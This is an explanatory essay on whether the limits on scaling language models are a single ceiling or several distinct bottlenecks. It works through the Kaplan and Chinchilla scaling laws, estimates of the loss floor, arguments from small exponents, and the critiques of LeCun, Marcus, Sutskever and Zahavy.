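# Whether limits on language model scaling form a single ceiling or several distinct bottlenecks

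## How language models are scaled and what can limit them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. For most of the past decade, developers improved these models chiefly by enlarging the network and training it with more text and computing power. Practitioners call this scaling. It has worked for so long, and now costs so much, that people argue about when and why it will stop working. Much of the argument concerns a few quantities and one formula that connects them.

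### The quantities

A model handles text in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a customer help page, gives the rule of thumb that a token in English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside its network, and its size is the number of parameters. Most leading models use a network design, or architecture, called the transformer, in which an "attention" mechanism determines which parts of the input matter most for each prediction.

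Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run an enormous corpus through the model in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a slightly higher probability to the tokens that came next in the text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

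Researchers measure success in pretraining by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. The loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8. At a loss of 2, the correct token typically gets a probability of about one in seven. Losses are comparable only between models tested on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

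Training compute is the total arithmetic done in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For most purposes, it can be estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. For every token, computing the prediction takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in detail for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and came within about 10% of the estimate each time. By choosing a model size and a number of tokens, a developer therefore also sets the training compute.

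Scaling now includes reinforcement learning (RL) and inference compute as well as pretraining. In RL, which follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit RL well because a computer can check the answers. Inference compute is the computing power used when a finished model answers, for instance to produce a long chain of intermediate reasoning before the reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from size alone. Ord (2025) describes the same shift in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* and adds that developers can use inference compute either to serve users or inside the laboratory as part of a more elaborate training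 programme. The formula below covers pretraining only.

### Power laws and the Chinchilla formula

A power law is a relation of the form y = ax^b, so multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor, whatever the value of x. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that power laws appear throughout the sciences, often over many orders of magnitude.

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformer language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss fell as a power of model size, of data and of compute, so long as the other inputs were not in short supply. The exponent for size was about 0.076, which means that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Halving the loss by increasing size alone would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters, if the trend held that far. The relation is a straight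 line on logarithmic axes, which is easy to mistake for steady gains. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their range, though they pointed out that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Hoffmann and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, built the flattening in. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with one expression:

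L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. The formula is usually called the Chinchilla formula, after the model the same team built to test its predictions.

E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. It is above zero because even perfect knowledge of how text behaves would not reveal for certain which word a writer will choose next. The term in N is the loss added by limited model size, because a transformer with finitely many parameters falls short of the ideal predictor even if it is trained perfectly. The term in D is the loss added by limited data, because training uses a finite sample and stops after a finite number of steps. Dynomight, in *First principles on AI scaling*, calls the three terms irreducible error, model error and data error.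 A and B set the scale of the last two terms, and the exponents determine how fast each one shrinks as N or D grows.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about the same training compute but had four times the parameters and far fewer tokens. The formula splits their predicted losses as follows.

| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
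|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.99 |

(The Chinchilla column adds up to 1.94 before rounding.) The smaller model, Chinchilla, has the lower loss because Gopher's extra size reduced loss by less than its shortage of text increased it. In tests, Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including the multiple-choice exams in MMLU, where it averaged 67.5%, an improvement of more than 7%.

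So even this one formula has three separate terms, and reducing one does not reduce the others. Chinchilla's predicted loss would fall only to 1.85 with unlimited parameters and the same text, or to 1.77 with unlimited text and the same 70 billion parameters. Reaching the floor, which makes up about 87% of the total, would take unlimited amounts of both. The floor's value is somewhat uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the original charts and got 1.82.

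Such numbers call for some caution. Even the worked example above is an extrapolation, because Chinchilla is more than four times the size of the largest models in the fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models, not universal theorems, because their slopes can differ between experimental regimes. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which examines the difficulties of fitting such laws, still calls the approach widely used. The approach also produced a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, that ratio is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget, and many developers deliberately go far above it to get a small model that is cheap to run.

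The history of the rule also shows that researchers can easily misjudge which input is scarce. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly into size, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Developers followed this advice, and several of the largest models of the time were trained on about 300 billion tokens whatever their size. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended growing both in equal proportion, and concluded that those models had been trained on far too little text. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, later used over 900 training runs to find out why the two teams had disagreed. They found that Kaplan's team had left the network's last layer out of the compute count, used a warm-up phase too long for small models, and not tuned the optimiser to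 each model's size. Correcting these problems brought the results into close agreement with Hoffmann's. For about two years, then, the field had prioritised size when it was short of data, because of details in how one team ran its small experiments.

### Three meanings of "limit"

People who say that scaling has hit a wall can mean at least three different things.

People who say that scaling is reaching a limit may mean that an input is running out. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever spoke of "peak data". He said that computing power keeps growing but, as The Decoder quoted him, "we have but one internet". The Chinchilla formula doesn't include this limit on supply, because D, the number of training tokens, can take any value. Data could run out even if each additional token were still as useful as ever.

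Or they may mean that each further unit of input improves the model less. The same report in The Decoder cites Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini models, who had said that every improvement now took exponentially more effort and resources. This follows from the shape of a power law, even if no input runs out, and it was as true in 2020 as it is today. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, doubling the text lowers the predicted loss by 0.029, the next doubling by 0.024 and the one after that by 0.020, although each requires twice as many tokens as the last. Halving both penalties would take 7.7 times the parameters and 12 times the tokens, hence about 90 times the compute, and would bring the loss from 1.94 to 1.81. Dynomight estimated that a reduction of that size would raise the cost of a training run from around $2.5 million to around $230 million, at the hardware rental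 prices of the time. Whether that counts as a wall depends on what a drop of 0.12 nats is worth to the buyer, which can't be determined from the formula.

Finally, a limit can mean that the method cannot reach the goal at any scale. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, holds this view of language models. In a May 2025 interview transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that merely scaling them up would never produce human-level AI. Brown University (2026), reporting on a later lecture, says he sees the approach as essentially a dead end. Unlimited text and chips would not answer this objection. The objection also depends on the goal, so a company that wants a better programming assistant may never come near the limit LeCun has in mind.

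The floor in the formula is a limit on text prediction, which is a different kind of limit from LeCun's. A model that reached the floor would predict text as well as possible, but what else it could do would still be an open question. Dynomight, while making a hopeful case for scale, concedes that the link between loss and anything people would call intelligence is a guess from very few observations, and that reducing the loss further might achieve a great deal or rather little.

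People can confuse different meanings of a scaling limit in conversation. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the interviewer told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that several people in the field now saw diminishing returns from language models. Marcus applied the phrase to his 2022 essay "Deep Learning is Hitting a Wall", which he said was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. Whether returns are shrinking is a separate question from whether scaling can reach AGI, so one can accept either claim and reject the other.

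Sutskever's remark shows why the difference matters for forecasts. He named AI agents, synthetic data (text that models generate for training) and more inference compute as possible ways to continue making progress. In his account, the supply of internet text is a bottleneck, the scarcest requirement at a given time. Once a bottleneck is relieved, progress can resume until another requirement becomes the limit. LeCun's dead end is a ceiling, a level that no amount of further scaling by the same method can pass.

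### The question and the positions

Are the limits on scaling language models a single ceiling, or several bottlenecks with different causes and different remedies?

On the single-ceiling view, one cause limits what scaling can achieve. Some proponents think the cause is the scaling laws' small exponents and floor on loss. Others think it is learning from text, because text leaves out too much of the world no matter how much of it a model is trained on. LeCun, who is in the second group, wants systems that learn from images, video, audio and other sources, and that can predict the consequences of their own actions.

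On the layered view, scaling has several distinct limits, and each is overcome by a different kind of change. The limits usually proposed are the supply of data, model size and the hardware needed for training, the architecture, and modality (the kind of data a model takes in). People who hold this view disagree about whether these limits apply one after another or several at once.

Expectations about the outcome differ as much as the diagnoses. Fortune (2026) reported that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, forecast "Nobel-level" scientific research by AI in several fields within two years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%, though not with models built exactly like today's, and thought "one or two more breakthroughs" might be needed first.

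## The case that scaling laws point to one ceiling

Some people who expect a single ceiling base their case on the scaling laws themselves, citing either the floor on loss or the small exponents. In a short passage near the end of their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues argued from the floor and estimated how much compute would bring a model to its limit. Developers have since used well over that amount, so the estimate is one of the few claims in this debate with a clear result.

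### The crossing of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues fitted two curves that could not both hold forever. In the first, loss falls as C^-0.050 when a compute budget C is used optimally. In the second, loss falls as D^-0.095 when the only constraint is the amount of training text, measured as D tokens.

Comparing the data and compute curves requires knowing how much text a compute-efficient run uses. The team had found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, which leaves little of any added compute for more text. If no text is repeated, D grows only as C^0.26. Substituting this into the data curve gives an exponent of 0.095 × 0.26, or about 0.025, which the paper rounds to 0.03. The lowest loss that the text in an efficient run allows therefore falls as C^-0.03, while the compute curve falls as C^-0.050. The compute curve starts higher but falls faster, so it eventually passes below the data curve.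 Beyond that point, following the compute curve would require a lower loss than the training text allows.

The curves cross at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days of compute, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so they cross at about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That was several orders of magnitude beyond anything the team had trained.

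Their first interpretation was that the fitted laws must break down at or before this point. They then offered a bolder conjecture. If a model cannot usefully grow past 10^12 parameters without a different kind of data requirement, perhaps it has by then extracted all the reliable information in text. The loss of 1.7 would then be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, which is the floor on loss, and transformers would reach their maximal performance at that point.

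Kaplan and colleagues called the numbers highly uncertain and thought they could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction. The paper's own constants support this. An efficient run of one petaflop/s-day uses 4 × 10^10 tokens according to the main text, but 2 × 10^10 according to the appendix. The curves cross at about 8,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7 with the appendix figure, and at about 106,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.5 with the main-text figure. Doubling this one constant therefore raises the compute at the supposed ceiling about thirteenfold.

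### What became of the prediction

According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Its training compute is usually estimated at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 23 times the compute at the 2020 crossing and about twice the higher of the two figures above. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, at between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Runs of the size once predicted to exhaust what models can learn from language are now routine. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month. At that rate, a run at the 2020 crossing would take less than an hour and a half.

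Models kept improving past the predicted crossing, as a later section describes. This is indirect evidence against the predicted location, because the conjecture is about loss, developers seldom publish comparable losses, and some of the improvement came from changes other than scale. The better reason to reject that location is that its derivation no longer holds.

Kaplan's crossing depends on training text growing slowly with compute (C), as C^0.26. If model size and text grow equally, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, text grows as about C^0.5. Kaplan's data curve then has an exponent of 0.095 × 0.5, or 0.0475, almost the same as the compute curve's 0.050. The two lines are nearly parallel, so the crossing moves beyond any conceivable training run. Kaplan's own measurements of overfitting already implied that text should grow faster, as C^0.54. In the Chinchilla formula, a crossing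 is impossible because the model-size term keeps every run's loss above the sum of the floor and the data term.

Porian and colleagues had traced Kaplan's finding that training text should grow slowly with compute to details of his team's small experiments. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reproduced the finding without training any models. It used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models of the sizes Kaplan's team had trained, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into the vectors the network works on. The simulated models gave an exponent for model size close to Kaplan's 0.73. Kaplan's exponent therefore described small models fairly well, but it was a mistake to extend it to models a thousand times larger.

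This rules out the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected the ceiling, but not the floor itself. The Chinchilla formula also has a floor, at 1.69, close to the 1.7 at Kaplan's crossing. The match should not be taken as confirmation, because the two teams used different text and different tokenizers, and small changes in the fitting move each number by a tenth of a nat or more.

### How well anyone knows the floor

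The floor is estimated by extending a fitted curve to infinite model size and infinite data. Nobody has observed it directly, so the estimate is only as reliable as the fit. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues puts the floor at 1.817 with a standard error of 0.03, about four standard errors above the original 1.693. One of the original paper's lead researchers confirmed that the difference arose because the team had averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them, which made the optimiser stop too early. The refit is also imperfect, because it uses only 240 of the more than 400 training runs and takes its losses from the colours of points in a published chart, which are accurate only to about 0.01.

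A difference of 0.12 nats is small relative to a total loss of 1.94, but large relative to the loss that scaling can still remove. Chinchilla is 0.25 nats above the floor with the original constants and 0.16 with the refitted ones, so better curve fitting cut the estimated room for improvement by more than a third. The refit also has a larger exponent for data, 0.37 instead of 0.28, so the smaller gap closes faster as data grows.

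Language has no single loss floor. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the constants in their scaling laws depend on the tokenizer and have no fundamental meaning. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves more uncertainty about each piece, which raises the floor per token without making the text harder to predict.

The floor also depends on how much preceding text a model can see. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured how uncertainty about the next token declines as the context gets longer. In their fit, the gap between the uncertainty after n tokens and its eventual limit is proportional to n^-0.27 on Wikipedia articles and n^-0.33 on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At the Wikipedia rate, doubling the context removes about 17% of the gap. Their measurements cover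 only a few tens of tokens, and the rate may change over longer stretches. But if the gap keeps shrinking at a similar rate, a floor fitted to models with a 1,024-token context, like Kaplan's, is too high for a model with a 100,000-token context.

The idea that one number describes the limit comes partly from the Chinchilla formula. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that this formula often fits noticeably worse than separate curves for model size and for data, and that it lacks theoretical support. In their separate curves, the constant term changes with whichever quantity they hold fixed.

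### How far the curves can be trusted

Forecasts of loss can nevertheless be very accurate. Will Held and colleagues trained Delphi, a series of open models of increasing size, and registered a forecast of the largest model's loss in advance. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast used 300 times less compute than the largest run and came within 0.2% of its final loss. That run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using 10^23 FLOP. Held described the method in a May 2026 post, "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit".

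The forecast's error of 0.2% is small even relative to the expected fall in loss. This is a stricter test than a percentage of total loss, which can make a forecast look too accurate because most of the total is irreducible. By the Chinchilla formula, the loss would fall by roughly 0.44 nats over such a range of compute, and an error of 0.2% is about 0.004 nats, or 1% of that fall.

*Ambiguous Fits* gives a reason for caution about extrapolating scaling laws to 300 times more compute. It fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to each of four published sets of training runs, including Delphi, then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Part of the spread arose because the standard procedure stopped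 short of the best fit. But in a test on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

Both results can be true, because a careful team can forecast a much larger run even when the quality of the fit alone doesn't show which of several good fits will turn out right. The Delphi forecast provides little evidence about a ceiling. Its largest run used about a ninth of the compute at Kaplan's crossing, and a run that lands on a smooth curve is only weak evidence of where the curve flattens.

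### The argument from small exponents

A second version of the case does not depend on the loss having a floor. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) puts most published exponents between 0.05 and 0.10. It accepts that such curves have no wall in the strict sense, since more resources always lower the loss, but argues that scaling with exponents this small is unsustainable, above all in energy. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the resources, a calculation Coveney and Succi had made a year earlier in *The wall confronting large language models*.

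If reducible loss falls with Kaplan's compute exponent of 0.05, halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. For comparison, a typical method for solving equations on a grid halves its error with about 1.4 times as many grid points. Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling and are considered slow to converge, need four times as many samples.

The million-fold figure comes from a scaling law without a floor, which treats the entire loss as reducible. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor can easily understate the exponents by more than a factor of two. The Chinchilla formula includes a floor and gives the 90-fold increase worked out earlier, and the floor accounts for most of the difference between the two figures.

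Succi and colleagues discuss this objection, which they call the pedestal effect, and think it changes nothing. They write the loss as p + (1 − p)/N^α, where N is the amount of resources, p is the floor as a share of the starting loss, and α is about 1/3, close to Chinchilla's value. The local exponent, which is the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes at a given N, starts near 1/3 if p is small and falls towards zero once N is well above ((1 − p)/p)^3. If the floor is only 1% of the starting loss, this threshold is about a million, far below the size of modern datasets. Large models therefore have a small local exponent regardless of α.

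The algebra is correct, but it counts the floor as error. A perfect predictor of text would have a loss exactly at the floor, where the local exponent is zero, so on this measure scaling looks worse the closer a model gets to perfection. Under the formula, no gain in efficiency could halve Chinchilla's total loss of 1.94, because the result would be far below the floor. Failing to halve it is therefore not evidence against the method.

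The remaining argument is about cost. Halving the reducible loss takes 90 times the compute, so halving it twice takes 8,100 times. Epoch AI estimates that spending on large training runs grows 2.4-fold a year and that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If that growth continued and hardware prices stayed constant, one halving would take about five years, and a single training run would then cost tens of billions. This is a serious obstacle to relying on pretraining alone. But the cost falls when chips get cheaper or training methods improve, so it isn't a ceiling, which by definition would stay fixed.

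### Small changes in loss, large changes in ability

In the same passage as their conjecture about a ceiling, Kaplan and colleagues suggested that even a small fall in loss could represent a large gain in ability. Adding a random string of tokens to every test text would raise every model's loss by the same amount, because no model can predict the string. The percentage differences between models would shrink, though no model would have become worse at language. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the distance between a model's loss and the floor is the more meaningful measure.

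Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, gives a simple mechanism by which a small drop in loss can produce a large gain in task completion. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and a single wrong step ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 36.8% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.99% of the time completes 90%. If each step were one token, the average loss on those tokens would differ by only 0.0009 nats between the two models.

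In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested the Delphi models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores stayed at noise level until 10^22 FLOP and reached 25.9% at 10^23. By the Chinchilla formula, that last tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.13 nats, or 6%.

They also found that the ability had been growing long before it showed up on the plain test. When they showed each model a worked solution with half its words hidden, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOP scored above 7%, and scores rose smoothly with compute. In another version of the method, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. A curve fitted to such scores from models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP predicted the largest model's unaided score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary extrapolation from the same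 models was 13 points too low.

This weakens the inference from small exponents to small gains, but it doesn't make loss a reliable guide to task performance. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite research in which lower loss did not improve performance on tasks, and particular tasks can have their own ceilings.

### Where the exponents come from

The single-ceiling view would be stronger if language itself fixed the scaling exponents, because then no redesign of the model could make the curve steeper. Millidge (2025) takes roughly this position in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars, Not Ourselves*. He argues that the strengths of patterns in natural datasets follow a power law, with a few strong patterns and a long tail of weaker ones, and that any sufficiently flexible network learns them in order of strength. In his account, the data determine the exponent of the scaling law, while the architecture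 affects the constants in front of it.

Succi and colleagues rely on an older geometric argument by Sharma and Kaplan. If describing the data takes d independent coordinates, the data can be placed in a d-dimensional cube. Dividing that cube into N equal cells gives each cell sides of length N^(-1/d). If a model approximates a smooth function by a linear piece in each cell, its error scales as the square of that length and its squared error as the fourth power, so the loss falls as N^(-4/d). For d of about 100, which they take as typical of language models, the exponent is 0.04, and it is smaller still for less smooth functions. They conclude that any dataset with d above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1. But they introduce 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, so it can't show that the exponent is small.

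Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, trace the exponent to redundancy in the data and the smoothness of what the model has to learn. In a mixture of sources, the most redundant one determines the exponent for the whole. They prove their result for kernel regression, which uses a fixed set of features, and extend it to transformers under further assumptions. Cagnetta and colleagues object that theories of this type offer limited guidance, because language models learn their features during training. If Bi and Calhoun are nonetheless right, developers could steepen the curve by removing redundancy, and the exponent would depend more on the dataset they build than on language itself.

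Cagnetta and colleagues made the most testable proposal, which predicts the data exponent from two measurements of the text alone. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, which they describe as n^-β. In a sample of P tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about P^-0.5. A model can therefore use tokens only up to the distance where the real correlation falls to this noise level, and that distance grows as P^(1/2β). The second measurement is the one described earlier, the decline in uncertainty as the context gets longer, with exponent γ. More data lengthens the usable context, which lowers the uncertainty, so the loss should approach its limit as P^(-γ/2β).

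For TinyStories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which gives a predicted data exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia, the values are 0.265 and 0.94, which gives 0.141. The team trained transformers from scratch on both datasets and found exponents consistent with the predictions over most of the range. This is an impressive match for a theory with no adjustable constants. But the tests covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, while current models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. The team also compared the predictions with the raw loss, without subtracting a floor, so the results support the predicted slope but don't measure the floor.

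Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences in which nothing follows a power law. They generated the sequences by stepping at random from point to point in a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, and trained the models to predict the next step. The loss still fell as a power of both model size and data, and a power law fitted the results much better than an exponential did. They then trained models on a series of simplified versions of English. As the text became simpler, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

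So the power-law shape can come from the learner, while the exponent for size at least depends on the material. Estimates of the data exponent vary so widely that it is hard to call any of them a property of language:

| Fit | Floor | Data exponent | Extra text needed to halve the data-limited loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.095 | about 1,500 times |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, Wikipedia | not subtracted | 0.14 | about 140 times |
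| Cagnetta and colleagues, TinyStories | not subtracted | 0.185 | about 40 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.37 | 7 times |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, English | fitted for each model size | about 0.5 | 4 times |

The rows differ in text, tokenizer and model size, so they aren't measurements of the same quantity. Still, the three fits that subtract a floor have the three largest exponents.

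Cagnetta and colleagues think their result indicates a fundamental limit on language models, set only by the statistics of the text. But their derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, so they restrict the claim to learners that do. They expect shallow networks and kernel methods to fall short of this and scale worse. Some learners might also scale better. In artificial languages with a simple nested structure, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, learned from less data than transformers did. It is unknown whether any architecture has such an advantage on real text.

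## The case that learning from text is the ceiling

The other group of single-ceiling proponents think a model could predict text as well as possible and still lack something that human-level intelligence requires, so a steeper scaling curve would do little to address their concern. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus, Ilya Sutskever and Tom Zahavy have each argued a version of this view. They disagree about what is missing, and some of them claim much less than a fixed limit on progress.

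### What the critics claim

LeCun makes the most direct claim, that language models are very limited and are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He said this on 16 September 2026 at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he had left Meta to found a company, AMI. AMI builds "world models", which learn how an environment works so that they can predict what will happen in it. LeCun's design for them, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an internal representation of the environment instead of the next word. He also argues that children learn from a different source. By an estimate in *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a Vietnamese news article on his views, a four-year-old has taken in more data by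 eye than a typical large model gets from text.

The hard ceiling he describes applies only to language models. He sees none for neural networks in general, since JEPA also learns by prediction.

Marcus thinks the problem lies in how neural networks learn. In his 2022 essay, he argued that they need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules, and that scaling laws are observed regularities that might not last. An experiment from his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) shows the type of failure he has in mind. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. It then copied new even numbers correctly but got the last digit of odd numbers wrong, whereas a person would see at once that the rule is to copy. Today's models are vastly larger and copy numbers without trouble, so the example proves little about them. Marcus's view is that networks lack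 a mechanism for rules, and that a network trained on video would need one as much as a network trained on text.

Sutskever's December 2024 talk was mainly about the supply of training data. He compared the data to fossil fuel, The Decoder reported, and said that pretraining as we know it "will unquestionably end" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). But he finished by predicting superintelligent machines.

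A year later, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever gave a different reason for doubting scale. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that the field was now returning to research. He didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thinks the fundamental problem is that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but will probably have a worse career than a student who did well after 100 hours. Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but mathematics and programming are too recent for it to readily explain why people learn them so well. Sutskever infers that people may have a better way of learning.

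He takes the human example as proof that such a method exists, and expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. He told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", though they would continue to improve. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) records a clarification he posted days later, that scaling would keep delivering improvements without stalling but something important would still be missing. His claim that one ingredient is missing is compatible with years of further gains and, as he told Patel, with stupendous revenue for the companies making the models.

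### Zahavy and the jump to new axioms

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) gives the most detailed argument that learning from text is the ceiling. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asks whether an AI with the knowledge available to Albert Einstein could have invented general relativity, and concludes that current language models could not.

Zahavy relies on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's classification of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction starts with a surprising result and proposes a cause, or a new rule, that would explain it. Zahavy grants that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but calls them "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump to new axioms.

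His evidence is that physicists had little reason in the data to seek a new theory of gravity. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravitational and inertial mass are equal, which is why all bodies fall alike. Physicists knew of one anomaly, a small shift in Mercury's orbit, and blamed it on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error left to reduce. Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Objects the physicist released would seem to fall exactly as they do under gravity, and Einstein took the effects of acceleration and gravity to be the same thing.

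Zahavy thinks that this step depended on simulating a physical sensation, which a model trained on text can't do. He thinks a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, and might even catch the mistake about static fields that delayed Einstein and his collaborator Marcel Grossmann by two years. He therefore claims that models that learn only from text face a hard ceiling, which could be removed by giving the AI a physically consistent world model in which it can intervene, for example by cutting the elevator's cable to see what happens.

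The argument about missing error applies better to a model trained on astronomical measurements than to one trained on physicists' writings. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein was motivated by a conflict between Newton's action at a distance and the field theories of electromagnetism, and an AI searching the literature could plausibly find such a contradiction. He argues that language models can't choose the axioms that resolve it. He offers no experiment to support this, and the standard is extreme, since a model could fail to invent general relativity and still match nearly every working scientist.

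Other researchers question whether the jump needs a body or a simulated one. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that embodiment may be sufficient for abduction but not always necessary. It cites a proposed exception, recognising that two independently developed structures are equivalent. Zahavy similarly concedes that in mathematics the thing to simulate is the abstract landscape of formal systems. If so, sensory data can't be a general requirement for new axioms. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) accepts his question for mathematics, but finds that none of Peirce's three modes of inference alone explains where new mathematical content comes from.

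LeCun and Sutskever lead companies that are pursuing alternatives, and Zahavy's employer develops world models. Their diagnoses deserve the same skepticism as forecasts from companies that sell language models, because both groups have a stake in the answer.

### Whether an imitator can exceed its sources

The popular version of the case is that a model trained to imitate human text can't exceed what the text contains. Patel put this objection to Sutskever in March 2023, when he was still at OpenAI, and Sutskever rejected it. He said that predicting what people write requires working out the thoughts, feelings and ideas that lead them to write it, and that a model that had learned this from ordinary people could extrapolate to a person of much greater insight, even if no such person exists. He gave no experimental evidence, and he expected the extrapolation to work only "to a pretty decent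 degree".

Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Suppose a page shows a very large number followed by its prime factors. The author may have started with the factors and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reading left to right sees the product first and would have to factorise it to predict the rest. Next-token prediction therefore still rewards improvement beyond the ability of the people who wrote the text, although training may never produce that improvement.

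A model can also outscore the people it imitates through a simpler mechanism that requires no extrapolation. Suppose 60% of people answer each question in a quiz correctly, and the rest give many different wrong answers. A perfect imitator gives the correct answer a probability of 60%. It scores 60% on average, like the people it learned from, if it samples answers according to its probabilities, but 100% if it always picks the most probable answer.

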